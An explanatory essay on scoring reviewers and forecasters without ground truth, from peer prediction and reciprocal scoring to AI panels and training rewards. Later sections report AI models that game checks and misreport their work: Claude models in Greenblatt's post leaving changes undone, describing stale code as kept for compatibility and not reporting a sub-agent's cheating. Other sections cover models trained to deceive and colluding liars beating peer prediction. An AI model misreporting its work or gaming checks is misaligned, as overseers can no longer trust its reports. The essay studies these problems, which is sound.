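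Suppose Ann skips the reading and always says "good". If the chain treats her reports as if she had done the reading, she earns an average of −0.105. If it treats them as uninformative, her report doesn't change the forecast of Ben's report, and she earns ln 1 = 0. Both are less than 0.128.

The chain can make careful reading worthwhile by multiplying all the scores by a constant. If two hours of reading cost Ann $300 and raise her average score by 0.233 nats, each nat must be worth about $1,290. A single disagreement would then cost her about $890. To guarantee that no reviewer loses money, the chain would have to add $890 to every payment, and would pay an average of about $1,060 for $300 worth of reading.

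### When every reviewer gives the same answer

Honesty is Ann's best choice only if she expects Ben to be honest. If both always say "bad", each earns 0.560 on every plan, more than four times what honest reviewers earn, and neither can gain by changing their answer alone. If both always say "good", each earns 0.288. Game theorists call these *uninformative equilibria*. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that truth-telling is typically not the equilibrium that gives the highest reward.

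Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), tested whether people find these equilibria. They recruited nearly 2,000 online workers to play a game about Halloween. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each player sees one sweet from the house and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays the players by comparing their reports.

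Under the first payment rule, players averaged $0.91 if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. The share of three-player games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% over 20 rounds, while only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. When always claiming M&M's and always claiming gummy bears paid the same, players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, in 36% of games. Gao and colleagues then tried rules for four players that made unanimous answers unstable or paid poorly for them. Players mostly stopped giving unanimous answers, but no game ended with everyone honest.

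Two-thirds of the players paid a flat $0.90 reported honestly in every round. They played alone, without seeing anyone else's reports, and honesty took no effort because the screen showed them the sweet. A reviewer with a forty-page plan can save hours by saying "good" without reading it, and Gao and colleagues think peer prediction may suit such cases better. In their peer prediction game, the same people also saw one another's reports for 20 or 30 rounds, which helped them coordinate.

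Other experiments had better results. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) describe a polling platform on which peer prediction did about as well as prediction markets and could be used for many more kinds of question. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. A related scoring method penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

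### What the methods have to assume

Miller and colleagues' method requires the 60%, 80% and 30% in advance, and all the reviewers must believe the same numbers. A chain that has commissioned thousands of reviews could estimate them, but a research team choosing a project for the first time could only guess.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not need these numbers. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The answer earns:

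ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 30% of a large panel say that a rival will open shops near the closed ones, and the geometric mean of the panel's predictions for that share was 20%. Saying yes earns ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41. If 70% say no and the geometric mean of the predictions was 78%, saying no earns −0.11. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the panel does. The respondents must share starting beliefs, but the buyer doesn't need to know them. The original version also needs a panel large enough that no single answer changes the shares much. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version for small groups.

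*Multi-task* mechanisms replace these beliefs with data from many tasks. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) had each reviewer judge several items, and paid for agreement on the same item minus the agreement expected between different items. With the rates in the example, Ann and Ben agree about the same plan 76% of the time. Ann's report on one plan matches Ben's report on another 52% of the time, so honest reviewers earn 0.24 on average. Reviewers who always say "good" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. In 2016, Shnayder and co-authors extended the approach to more than two possible answers.

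This approach assumes that the items are similar and that reviewers treat them all the same way. A chain with a single closure plan can't use it directly, but it could mix the plan in with old ones from other retailers. Reviewers could also agree on something easier to judge than quality. If Ann and Ben both say "good" whenever a plan is well written, and 60% of plans are, they always agree about the same plan and score 0.48, twice the honest score. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX, partly to study what happens when reviewers coordinate on low-information signals like this.

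*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy for written reviews. Its method uses a language model to estimate how much one review of a research paper helps to predict another. A second version measures only how much the review improves on a prediction made from the paper's abstract, so a reviewer scores little for repeating obvious points. A model first summarises the reviews, which removes differences of style. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised the scores GPT-4o gave as a judge, but did not significantly raise the scores from this method.

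*Surrogate scoring rules*, from Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen, score a forecast against an unreliable verdict instead of the true result. The buyer has to know how often the verdict is wrong, or estimate it from other people's reports on many questions. If it is wrong with probability e, whatever the truth, the score is:

((1 − e) × score if the verdict is right − e × score if it is wrong) ÷ (1 − 2e)

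Suppose Ann gives a 70% chance that the closures will raise profit, and the chain scores her forecast as 1 − (result − forecast)². She would score 0.91 if profit rose and 0.51 if it didn't. The chain asks a panel whose verdicts are wrong 20% of the time. By the formula, Ann scores 1.04 if the panel expects profit to rise and 0.38 if it doesn't. If profit will rise, her average score is 0.8 × 1.04 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.91, the same as if the chain had waited for the result.

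The formula works only with the panel's actual error rate. If the panel is wrong 35% of the time but the chain assumes 20%, a forecaster who believes the chance is 90% gets the best expected score by reporting 70%. The panel's mistakes also have to be unrelated to the forecaster's. If both rely on the same wrong sales estimate, the panel will usually confirm the forecast.

### Peer prediction with language models

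Miller and colleagues wanted their method to apply to reviews, but a table of probabilities can't cover every possible page of text. A language model can estimate how likely one piece of text is after another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this to score AI answers. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely participant B's answer is, first without seeing participant A's answer and then after seeing it. A earns:

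ln(chance of B's answer, given A's answer) − ln(chance of B's answer)

The program adds up these scores over every B and every expert, so four participants and one expert need 16 comparisons for each question. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, because it doesn't have to judge whether an answer is right. The expert's own score rises with the probability it gives to the answers B wrote.

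Their first theorem is that if all the models share the same starting beliefs, honest answers and honest probabilities form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score. The 0.560 that Ann and Ben scored by always saying "bad" doesn't contradict this, because the chain's table was based on honest reports. An expert trained to predict well would learn that everyone says "bad" and give that answer a 100% chance both before and after seeing Ann's report, so she would score zero. Qiu and colleagues did not train the experts on their scores in the experiments, so this protection remains theoretical.

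Their second theorem allows the models to have different starting beliefs, if those beliefs all come from one population and the groups of participants and experts are large. Suppose one report changes the chance of another by at most 0.69 nats, as in the reviewers' table, and starting beliefs differ by at most a factor of 1.36. The theorem then requires about 630 participants and as many experts to make it 95% certain that no reviewer can gain more than 0.1 nats by lying. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert.

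In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, with an expert that had only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a small model grade the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

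The experiments used models ranging from 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Most surprisingly, peer prediction detected deception better when the participants were much larger than the expert. Direct grading did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the grader's size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A witness makes little difference to a juror who can work out the answer alone, but a juror who can't relies heavily on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage.

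Weakness in the expert is therefore an advantage, and a strong expert can make the scores misleading. Qiu and colleagues also measured how well each method's scores matched whether an answer was correct, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or grader | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
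| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They note that all these correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong while a score can take any value. But with the largest expert, correct answers scored worse than wrong ones. The buyer has to choose the right expert, and Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. For strategy advice, the chain would have to wait years for those answers or use old cases.

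The main experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 fields, mostly from exams and similar tests. The questions had known right answers, which Qiu and colleagues hid from the scoring. When they averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A closure plan or a choice of research project has no answer key, and the skills it requires are probably closer to the humanities and general knowledge than to mathematics. The participants were models from 2024 or earlier, much weaker than current ones, although the trend with size suggests that stronger participants would not be a problem in themselves.

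### Judges who make the same mistake

All these methods reward answers that help to predict other answers. A true answer that reviewers reach independently does this, but a mistake they all make does it equally well. Miller and colleagues assume that raters' errors are independent of each other, given a product's true quality. Copies of one model break this assumption because they learned from the same data and have the same gaps.

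Suppose the closure plan assumes that customers of the twelve shops will switch to home delivery, and nine reviewers running on the same model accept this. The tenth reviewer, a regional manager, knows that many of these customers pay in cash and don't shop online, so she reports "bad". By the reviewers' table, she scores −0.693 against each of the nine, while they score an average of 0.179. If she expects a reviewer to say "good" with a probability above 56%, she can expect a higher score by saying "good" herself, and the chain would then lose the only report of the problem.

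Qiu and colleagues found much the same effect when several participants lied. With four participants and the 7-billion-parameter expert, one liar scored worse than the honest models, but two or three liars scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty mostly still scored better, though results were mixed when three of the four lied. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion and that it needs more research. Copies of a model can reach the same wrong answer without colluding or having any contact.

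Training a model on these scores could therefore reinforce a shared mistake, because each copy scores higher when it agrees with the others. If the agent that wrote the closure plan runs on the same model as its reviewers, they will also tend to accept the plan's assumptions.

Adding more copies doesn't fix this. The chain could test its reviewers on old closure plans with known results and count how often two of them are wrong about the same plan. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 4% of plans. If both are wrong about 15%, their errors have a correlation of (0.15 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.69. The number of independent reviewers that n such reviewers are worth is:

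n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent reviewers, and a thousand are still worth only about 1.5.

Xu and colleagues assume that two reviews are independent given the paper under review. Two copies of a model meet this condition if each writes its review separately, but both can still misread the same paragraph in the same way. To be useful as a check, their reviews would have to be independent given the truth, which nobody knows at the time.

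Choosing models from different developers should help. Qiu and colleagues tested a group of three model families, each with an honest and a deceptive version, and again found that weaker experts detected deception better. But they had instructed the deceptive models to lie, whereas models from different developers may make the same honest mistake because developers train them on much of the same public text.

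Gao, Liu and colleagues had six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank one another's answers in *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2026). On a set of general questions, the best method of combining their rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.37 on average, against 0.31 for the best single model. Agreement was strongest in mathematics and weaker in creative writing. The human rankings came from people who compared answers as soon as they saw them, so they don't show which answers worked out well later.

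The Bayesian truth serum treats dissent better. If 10% of a large panel object to the closure plan and the panel had predicted on average that 4% would, an objection scores ln(0.10 ÷ 0.04) = 0.92. A study by Prelec and Sebastian Seung used the method to find the right answer even when most people were wrong. But some of the panel have to see the problem, and on a panel of identical models perhaps none would.

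### Checking a forecaster against itself

A buyer can also test forecasts on delivery day without another reviewer, by asking several questions whose answers should be consistent. Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance that closing the shops will raise profit and, when the chain asks separately, a 60% chance that it won't. Somebody could sell the agent a 60p bet on each outcome that pays £1 if it wins, collecting £1.20 and paying out £1 whatever happens. The 20p profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

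Daniel Paleka and colleagues used this principle to build an automatic test of language models' forecasts. It generates logically linked questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it won't, and measures how much a bettor could gain from the forecasts. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately on questions whose answers had since become known. The researchers also published questions whose answers will be known by 2028, so others can check how well early consistency predicts later accuracy.

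Unlike peer prediction or reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict other forecasters' answers, this test can't reward a model for agreeing with its copies. It also works for one-off decisions and for the option the buyer turns down, because two forecasts can contradict each other even if neither event happens.

A forecaster can pass some consistency checks with uninformative answers. One who says 50% to every question gives an event and its opposite chances that add up to 100%. A check based on the chain rule of probability can catch this by asking for the chance that delivery orders double, the chance that profit rises if they do, and the chance that both happen. The first two answers imply 25% for the third, but the forecaster says 50%.

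A forecaster can also be consistent and wrong. If the agent believes that customers of the closed shops will order online, it may give a 90% chance that profit will rise, a 10% chance that it won't, and consistent answers to every related question. The chain would contain no contradiction, even though the regional manager is right about the customers who pay in cash.

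## Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict other forecasters

Nobody will look for the chain's cash-paying customers without a reward, and the results that could justify one are years away. Reciprocal scoring lets a buyer pay forecasters on the day they finish.

Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records on settled questions and split them into two independent teams that answer the same questions. A forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. Suppose the teams forecast how many months the payments company will need to add its second currency, and one team's median is six. A forecaster on the other team who said five has a squared error of 1, and one who said three has a squared error of 9. The company can ask and score the same question about the simpler design, which it will never build. As with the mask mandates, forecasters assume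 that the company adopts the design at once.

Reciprocal scoring only requires finding the difference between a forecaster's prediction of another team's median forecast and the actual median, whereas the peer prediction scores described earlier require an estimate of how likely one report is given another. A forecaster who thinks the other team is able and trying to be right should predict its median by trying to be right herself.

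### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes, which the study called Brier scoring. A second group could win the prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group entered a lottery for the prizes.

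The errors below are squared distances from the real outcome, rescaled so that the control group averages zero. Lower is better. The medians are negative because a few very bad forecasts raise the average.

| Group | People | Median error, best estimate | Median error, five points of the distribution | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
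| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the truth on best estimates. On the second measure, which covers the whole range of outcomes a forecaster thinks possible, it did slightly but significantly worse (p = 0.03). It achieved about two-thirds of Brier scoring's improvement over the control group.

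All ten questions resolved within a month, and participants got a link to past data for each. The study also didn't have two teams predict each other. Karger and colleagues paid the superforecasters for accuracy against real outcomes, which tied the reciprocal group's target to the truth, and told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, therefore considers the experiment closer to proxy scoring, in which people try to match a combined estimate that they trust more than their own.

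The participants may have followed that advice. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median than was the median of the group paid to match them. The experiment shows that people work harder when a trusted panel will grade them, but it doesn't show what two equally skilled teams would do if each knew that the other was only trying to match it.

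### Thirteen pandemic policies

The second study did use two teams. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen forecasters with good records spent two weeks estimating American deaths from COVID-19. They then estimated how many people would die under each of 13 options, made up of 11 single policies and two bundles of policies, if the government adopted it immediately. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. The table shows eight of the 13 options.

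| Policy | Deaths prevented in 2020, median forecast | Later studies |
|---|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order together | 48,000 | Not compared |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | Weak evidence compared with other measures |
| Ban on gatherings above 10 people | 22,250 | Not compared |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 | Stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools |
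| Closing schools | 15,000 | See the line above |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | Among the weakest evidence |
| Ban on gatherings above 50 people | 7,500 | Limits above 30 people were among the least effective |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | Not compared |

The forecasters' ranking of the policies mostly agrees with the later studies that Karger and colleagues cite, except on the stay-at-home order. Karger and colleagues suggest that this is because their version of the order was stricter than most real ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 blog post, offers another explanation, that the forecasters estimated the order's total effect while scientists measured what it added to restrictions already in place. The post also expresses doubt that agreement with the research proves much, because forecasters may simply find the best paper and report its results.

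The forecasts of total deaths can be checked more directly, and they were far too low. The forecasters expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters' prizes didn't reflect these errors because they depended only on the other team's median. The ranking of policies could still be right, but the estimates of lives saved by each are less certain.

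### The forecaster's best answer

Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about the truth, with strength α, and about matching the others, with strength π. Her loss is α × (forecast − truth)² + π × (forecast − the others' average)², plus the cost of her research. Let T be her best estimate of the truth and M her best estimate of the others' average. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, at α × (forecast − T) + π × (forecast − M) = 0, so:

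forecast = (α × T + π × M) ÷ (α + π)

The paper's text leaves out the division. With α = 1, π = 3, T = 7 months and M = 5 months, the forecast is 5.5 months, but without the division it would be 22.

In their model, each forecaster has one unbiased private signal and no other information. She has no reason to expect the others' estimates to be higher or lower than hers, so M equals T and she reports her true estimate.

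Real forecasters also share information. Suppose they have all read the agent's memo, which says three months. An honest forecaster would give weight w to her private evidence and 1 − w to the memo. Let a = α ÷ (α + π), the share of her motivation that comes from the truth. If the others give their private evidence weight k, their individual errors cancel out, and their average is k × truth + (1 − k) × memo. Her private evidence enters her estimate of the truth with weight w, so it enters her estimate of their average with weight k × w. Her own best weight is a × w + (1 − a) × k × w. In equilibrium this must equal k, which gives:

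k = a × w ÷ (1 − (1 − a) × w)

When w and a are both 0.5, k is one third, so she gives her private evidence a third of the weight instead of half. The table shows a large team's average forecast when w is 0.5 and the second currency will really take seven months.

| Share of motivation from truth (a) | Weight on private evidence (k) | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 5.0 months |
| 50% | 0.33 | 4.3 months |
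| 25% | 0.20 | 3.8 months |
| 10% | 0.09 | 3.4 months |
| 0% | 0 | 3.0 months |

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin derived an equivalent result in 2002 for people who want their answers to be both right and close to one another's. They also showed that better public information can leave such people worse off.

Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to make forecasters work harder. But a larger prize also raises π, which lowers a. If a is 50%, tripling the prize lowers a to 25%, and forecasters would then have to make their private evidence twice as precise to bring k back up to one third.

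Of the 19 forecasters in the pandemic study who answered a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven had treated their own team's median, even if wrong, as a good guide to the other team's. Three had thought they might have information that the other team lacked.

### Private information, laziness and collusion

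Karger and colleagues expect large teams to solve the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But only about five of the 50 would find it, and they would have to persuade roughly 20 others before the team's median forecast moved far. The remedy therefore depends on free discussion within teams, which Karger and colleagues also recommend. A team of 12, about the size of the teams in the pandemic study, would have a 28% chance of missing the fact altogether. If only one of the payments company's engineers knows about a fault in the bank's message format, an outside team of any size is unlikely to find it.

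Karger and colleagues' argument against laziness starts with three players who win only if all three give the same forecast. They could all agree on a guess that takes no work. But if one player always does the research and the others know it, only the researched answer can win. They note that this still holds with a million players, but it depends on a prize that requires everyone to agree. Under the rule they recommend, the target is a median, which a single diligent forecaster can't control. If 11 of the 12 people on each team repeat the memo's three months, both medians are three months, and the one diligent forecaster on each team loses money.

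Astral Codex Ten also points out that good forecasters who expect poor answers from the others will give poor answers themselves. Karger and colleagues also suggest making contributions to discussion visible and awarding prizes for well-argued reasons. These should help, but outside judges would have to assess the arguments, much as they would have to assess the original memo.

To prevent friends on different teams from coordinating their answers, Karger and colleagues would keep membership anonymous, monitor the discussions and add more teams. These measures would work against collusion between people, but not against mistakes that copies of one AI model share.

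A forecaster may also think that the other team is biased, as four of the 19 did. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records are known to be well calibrated. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved soon, about events that experts had given a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. A serious loss of customers' transfers is rare and may also be years away.

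### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, where feedback is slow. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied it to long-run questions that year, with 169 participants. Nobody can collect a prize if the world ends, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes, so the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of smaller events along the way, and correct guesses of other people's forecasts.

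The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Someone could win a prize for predicting both figures well without knowing which group was more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. But both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If two teams of superforecasters had predicted each other's answers to the AI questions, they would probably have made the same mistake and been rewarded for agreeing. These results also don't show whose forecast for 2100 is better. *Artificial General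 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes using track records to improve long-horizon forecasts as an open problem.

### Markets that pay by the last forecast

In reciprocal scoring, the other team never sees a forecaster's private evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, change this by having forecasters arrive one at a time and see all earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the truth. If the previous forecast was p, hers is q and the last one is r, she earns:

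r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose the market forecast is a 60% chance that the agent's design will allow a second currency within three months. An engineer who knows about the fault in the bank's message format lowers this to 40%. If later forecasters take her forecast into account and the market ends at 30%, she earns 0.16. If they ignore it and the market ends at 60%, she loses 0.08. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters gain nothing by all giving the same uninformed answer.

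The engineer might still exaggerate her forecast, because agreement on an extreme forecast pays more than agreement on a moderate one. To prevent this, the last forecaster must have enough independent evidence that the engineer's influence hardly matters. Suppose each forecaster has one clue that is right 70% of the time, and both outcomes are equally likely beforehand. By the formula of Srinivasan and colleagues, the last forecaster then needs at least 14 clues that the engineer hasn't seen. If clues are right 90% of the time, seven are enough. Forecasters at the end of the queue get a flat fee because too few people come after them, so a market with a dozen engineers might have nobody to score.

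These theorems apply to rational forecasters who start with the same beliefs and whose clues are independent given the truth. Thirty engineers who have read the same memo have far fewer than 30 independent clues.

### Panels of AI forecasters

AI makes large panels affordable, and buyers can quickly build a record of each model's accuracy. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested models on 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had an average squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But this record also covers only questions that resolve quickly.

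Bosse and colleagues also had three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent check how each question had turned out. Two copies with the same prompt disagreed with each other 70 times, and they each disagreed with the third copy, which had a different prompt, 100 to 102 times. None of the three would have rejected any question as impossible to settle, although a human expert rejected three in a random sample of 100. These copies were checking facts, not forecasting, but two panels of identical forecasters would probably share mistakes in the same way and earn high reciprocal scores.

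Shared instructions can also push a panel towards one answer. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether discussion improves AI forecasts. The models first forecast independently, but their prompt told them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That is often sensible advice, but if every member of both panels follows it, their agreement that little will change is weak evidence that they are right.

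*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting, compares models' forecasts with the human crowd's forecast on questions that don't have answers yet. A model can therefore match the crowd by looking up its current forecast, without doing any forecasting. The paper proposes showing models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it, but that improvement can't be measured until the question is answered.

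These studies did not have two AI panels predict each other. A direct test could borrow part of the design of *Prompting for Policy* (2025), which compared the median of about 2,000 forecasts by AI personas with the median of a panel of professional economists, and both with the data published later. Adding a second AI panel would let researchers check whether closer agreement between the panels meant smaller errors.

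### Two panels for the payments architecture

The payments company could set up two panels, each with outside engineers and models from several developers. For each design, both panels could forecast how long the second currency will take, how many hours a typical change will need, and how likely the system is to lose transfers within three years. The company would have the forecasts within days, including those for the design it rejects.

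The company should withhold the agent's memo and give the panels only the requirements and the two prototypes. Otherwise the memo's figure of three months will be the easiest number for everyone to agree on. The company should also collect evidence from its own engineers and send it to both panels before they forecast. Both panels would then know about the fault in the bank's message format, and neither would have to worry that the other had missed it. Reciprocal scoring doesn't reward the engineers for this evidence, so the company would have to pay them separately.

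The company can find the true answers to some of the questions. Lehmann notes that forecasters still have a reason to be honest even if the buyer might not check their forecasts against the truth. The company could ask how many hours each of six changes would take, draw one at random, have agents make it in both prototypes, and pay six times the normal score for that forecast. The forecasters don't know which change it will draw, so they do best to be honest about all six. The company would also learn from their errors who forecasts small changes well, but that skill might not carry over to events eighteen months away.

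For the slower questions, the company could score today's forecasts against those of a new panel in three months, after some real changes have gone through the system. It could then score that panel against another three months later, and so on. Astral Codex Ten discusses a similar chain of prediction markets for questions about the year 2100. The last panel would forecast shortly before the company finishes adding the currency. The company could then score that panel against the actual time taken, but only for the design it built.

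## Rewards paid before the outcome is known

The payments company can't score its last panel of forecasters until the second currency is working. By then it will have paid for the design and renewed its contract for the agent several times, and the agent's developer will have trained several newer models. The company and the developer have to base these decisions on what they can see early.

### What a training run can reward

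AI developers teach agents largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model so that it repeats whatever scored well. The score has to arrive before the training run ends. If the run lasts three months, the score for a payments system's design can't reflect its maintenance costs in its second year. The developer has to reward a result that is available sooner, such as passing automatic tests or winning the approval of a person or another model.

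In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for. Someone can learn to persuade Bob by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but can't learn to help him in the same way, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. An agent could likewise learn what persuades the directors of a shop chain much faster than it could learn what is good for the chain.

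People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. The measures work for a while and then stop matching what people want. Police forces that aim for fewer complaints may at first prevent crime and later hide their failures. Investors who want to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have changed it. People can fix each measure as it fails, but Christiano thinks the fixes will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will hand them to systems that also pursue easily measured goals.

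The essay offers no experiments, and its conclusion depends on whether people can repair measures as fast as AI systems find ways to game them. Delay makes this harder because the shop chain can correct its revenue index only when two-year results come in, while an agent might find a new way to inflate it every week.

### Work that looks finished

Greenblatt (2026) gives some evidence of an early stage of this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially where checking is hard.

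In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handles several tasks at once. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the model described the leftover code as kept for compatibility with earlier versions. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

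In another case, several agents worked in parallel to raise a score, and one cheated. The model that merged their work did not point out the cheating in its summary, but recognised it as soon as he asked about it. On some very hard tasks without a clean automatic grader, he saw models cheat well over half the time.

Greenblatt also used separate AI reviewers. They caught many of these problems, but misleading write-ups often persuaded them, and they sometimes preferred runs that had cheated and achieved less. His tailored prompts and reviews solved about 80% of one part of the problem and 50% of another.

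He suspects the habit comes from training. If graders can't easily check a task, a model may score better by skipping the parts where it would visibly fail and not mentioning them. This is a guess, and his evidence is one expert's experience with tasks at the limit of what the models could do, with no controlled comparison. In many of his examples, he finds it hard to tell poor motives from poor ability. An employee of an AI company replied that the post had convinced him the behaviour was more common than he had thought, but described it as a set of learned habits, not a strategy. He added that the models generally admit mistakes when people ask directly.

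Anthropic has released several newer models since then. One commenter found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, left less work unfinished. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that, for work like his, the problem would shrink greatly within a year, and a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work. He expected commercial pressure to fix the faults that customers notice and measure most easily. Customers who buy work with delayed results may notice its faults only after years.

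### Work that is only hard to check now

A reader of Greenblatt's post replied that much of this work is hard to check only at first. A strategy memo that nobody can judge on delivery becomes much easier to judge six months later, when its predictions have come true or failed. AI companies already see some late signals, such as complaints weeks after the work, and an agent could collect more by asking the user to report back in six weeks. The same reader accepted that some work can't be judged in any reasonable time. For example, two years may not be enough to show whether a research agenda is any good.

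Developers could use such late results to train the next model, as long as lessons from the old model's results still apply. This would help most with forecasts and with code that fails in use. It would help less with the advice to close twelve shops, because the memo's predictions could all come true even if another plan would have earned more.

Waiting for real results before rewarding a model removes one incentive to deceive the buyer, but Greenblatt warns that it can create another. A model rewarded for how projects turn out months later may learn to optimize for how they appear at that point. It could then gain from hiding its shortcuts for longer or tampering with late measurements.

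Developers can also simulate the later result and show it to whoever rates the work. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a language model in place of human raters. One version learned from the rater's immediate ratings and the other from ratings it gave after seeing a simulation of part of what followed. In a later study with human users, the version trained on immediate ratings scored marginally higher right after the conversation, but satisfaction with it fell once users learned how things had turned out. The researchers detected no such fall for the other version (p = 0.90), though this doesn't prove that there was none. The method needs a simulation that resembles what would really happen, which is hard to provide for a payments system's first eighteen months.

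### Rewarding the steps

Process supervision scores each step of the work instead of only its result. An overseer can approve the requirements list, database choice and test plan for a payments design on the day the agent produces them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, point out a weakness. Training usually still credits each step with the scores of all the steps after it. The agent therefore learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, including early steps that make the final score easier to fake. Their own method, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the later scores:

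ordinary training: credit for a step = its score + expected scores of all later steps

MONA: credit for a step = its score + the overseer's approval of the step

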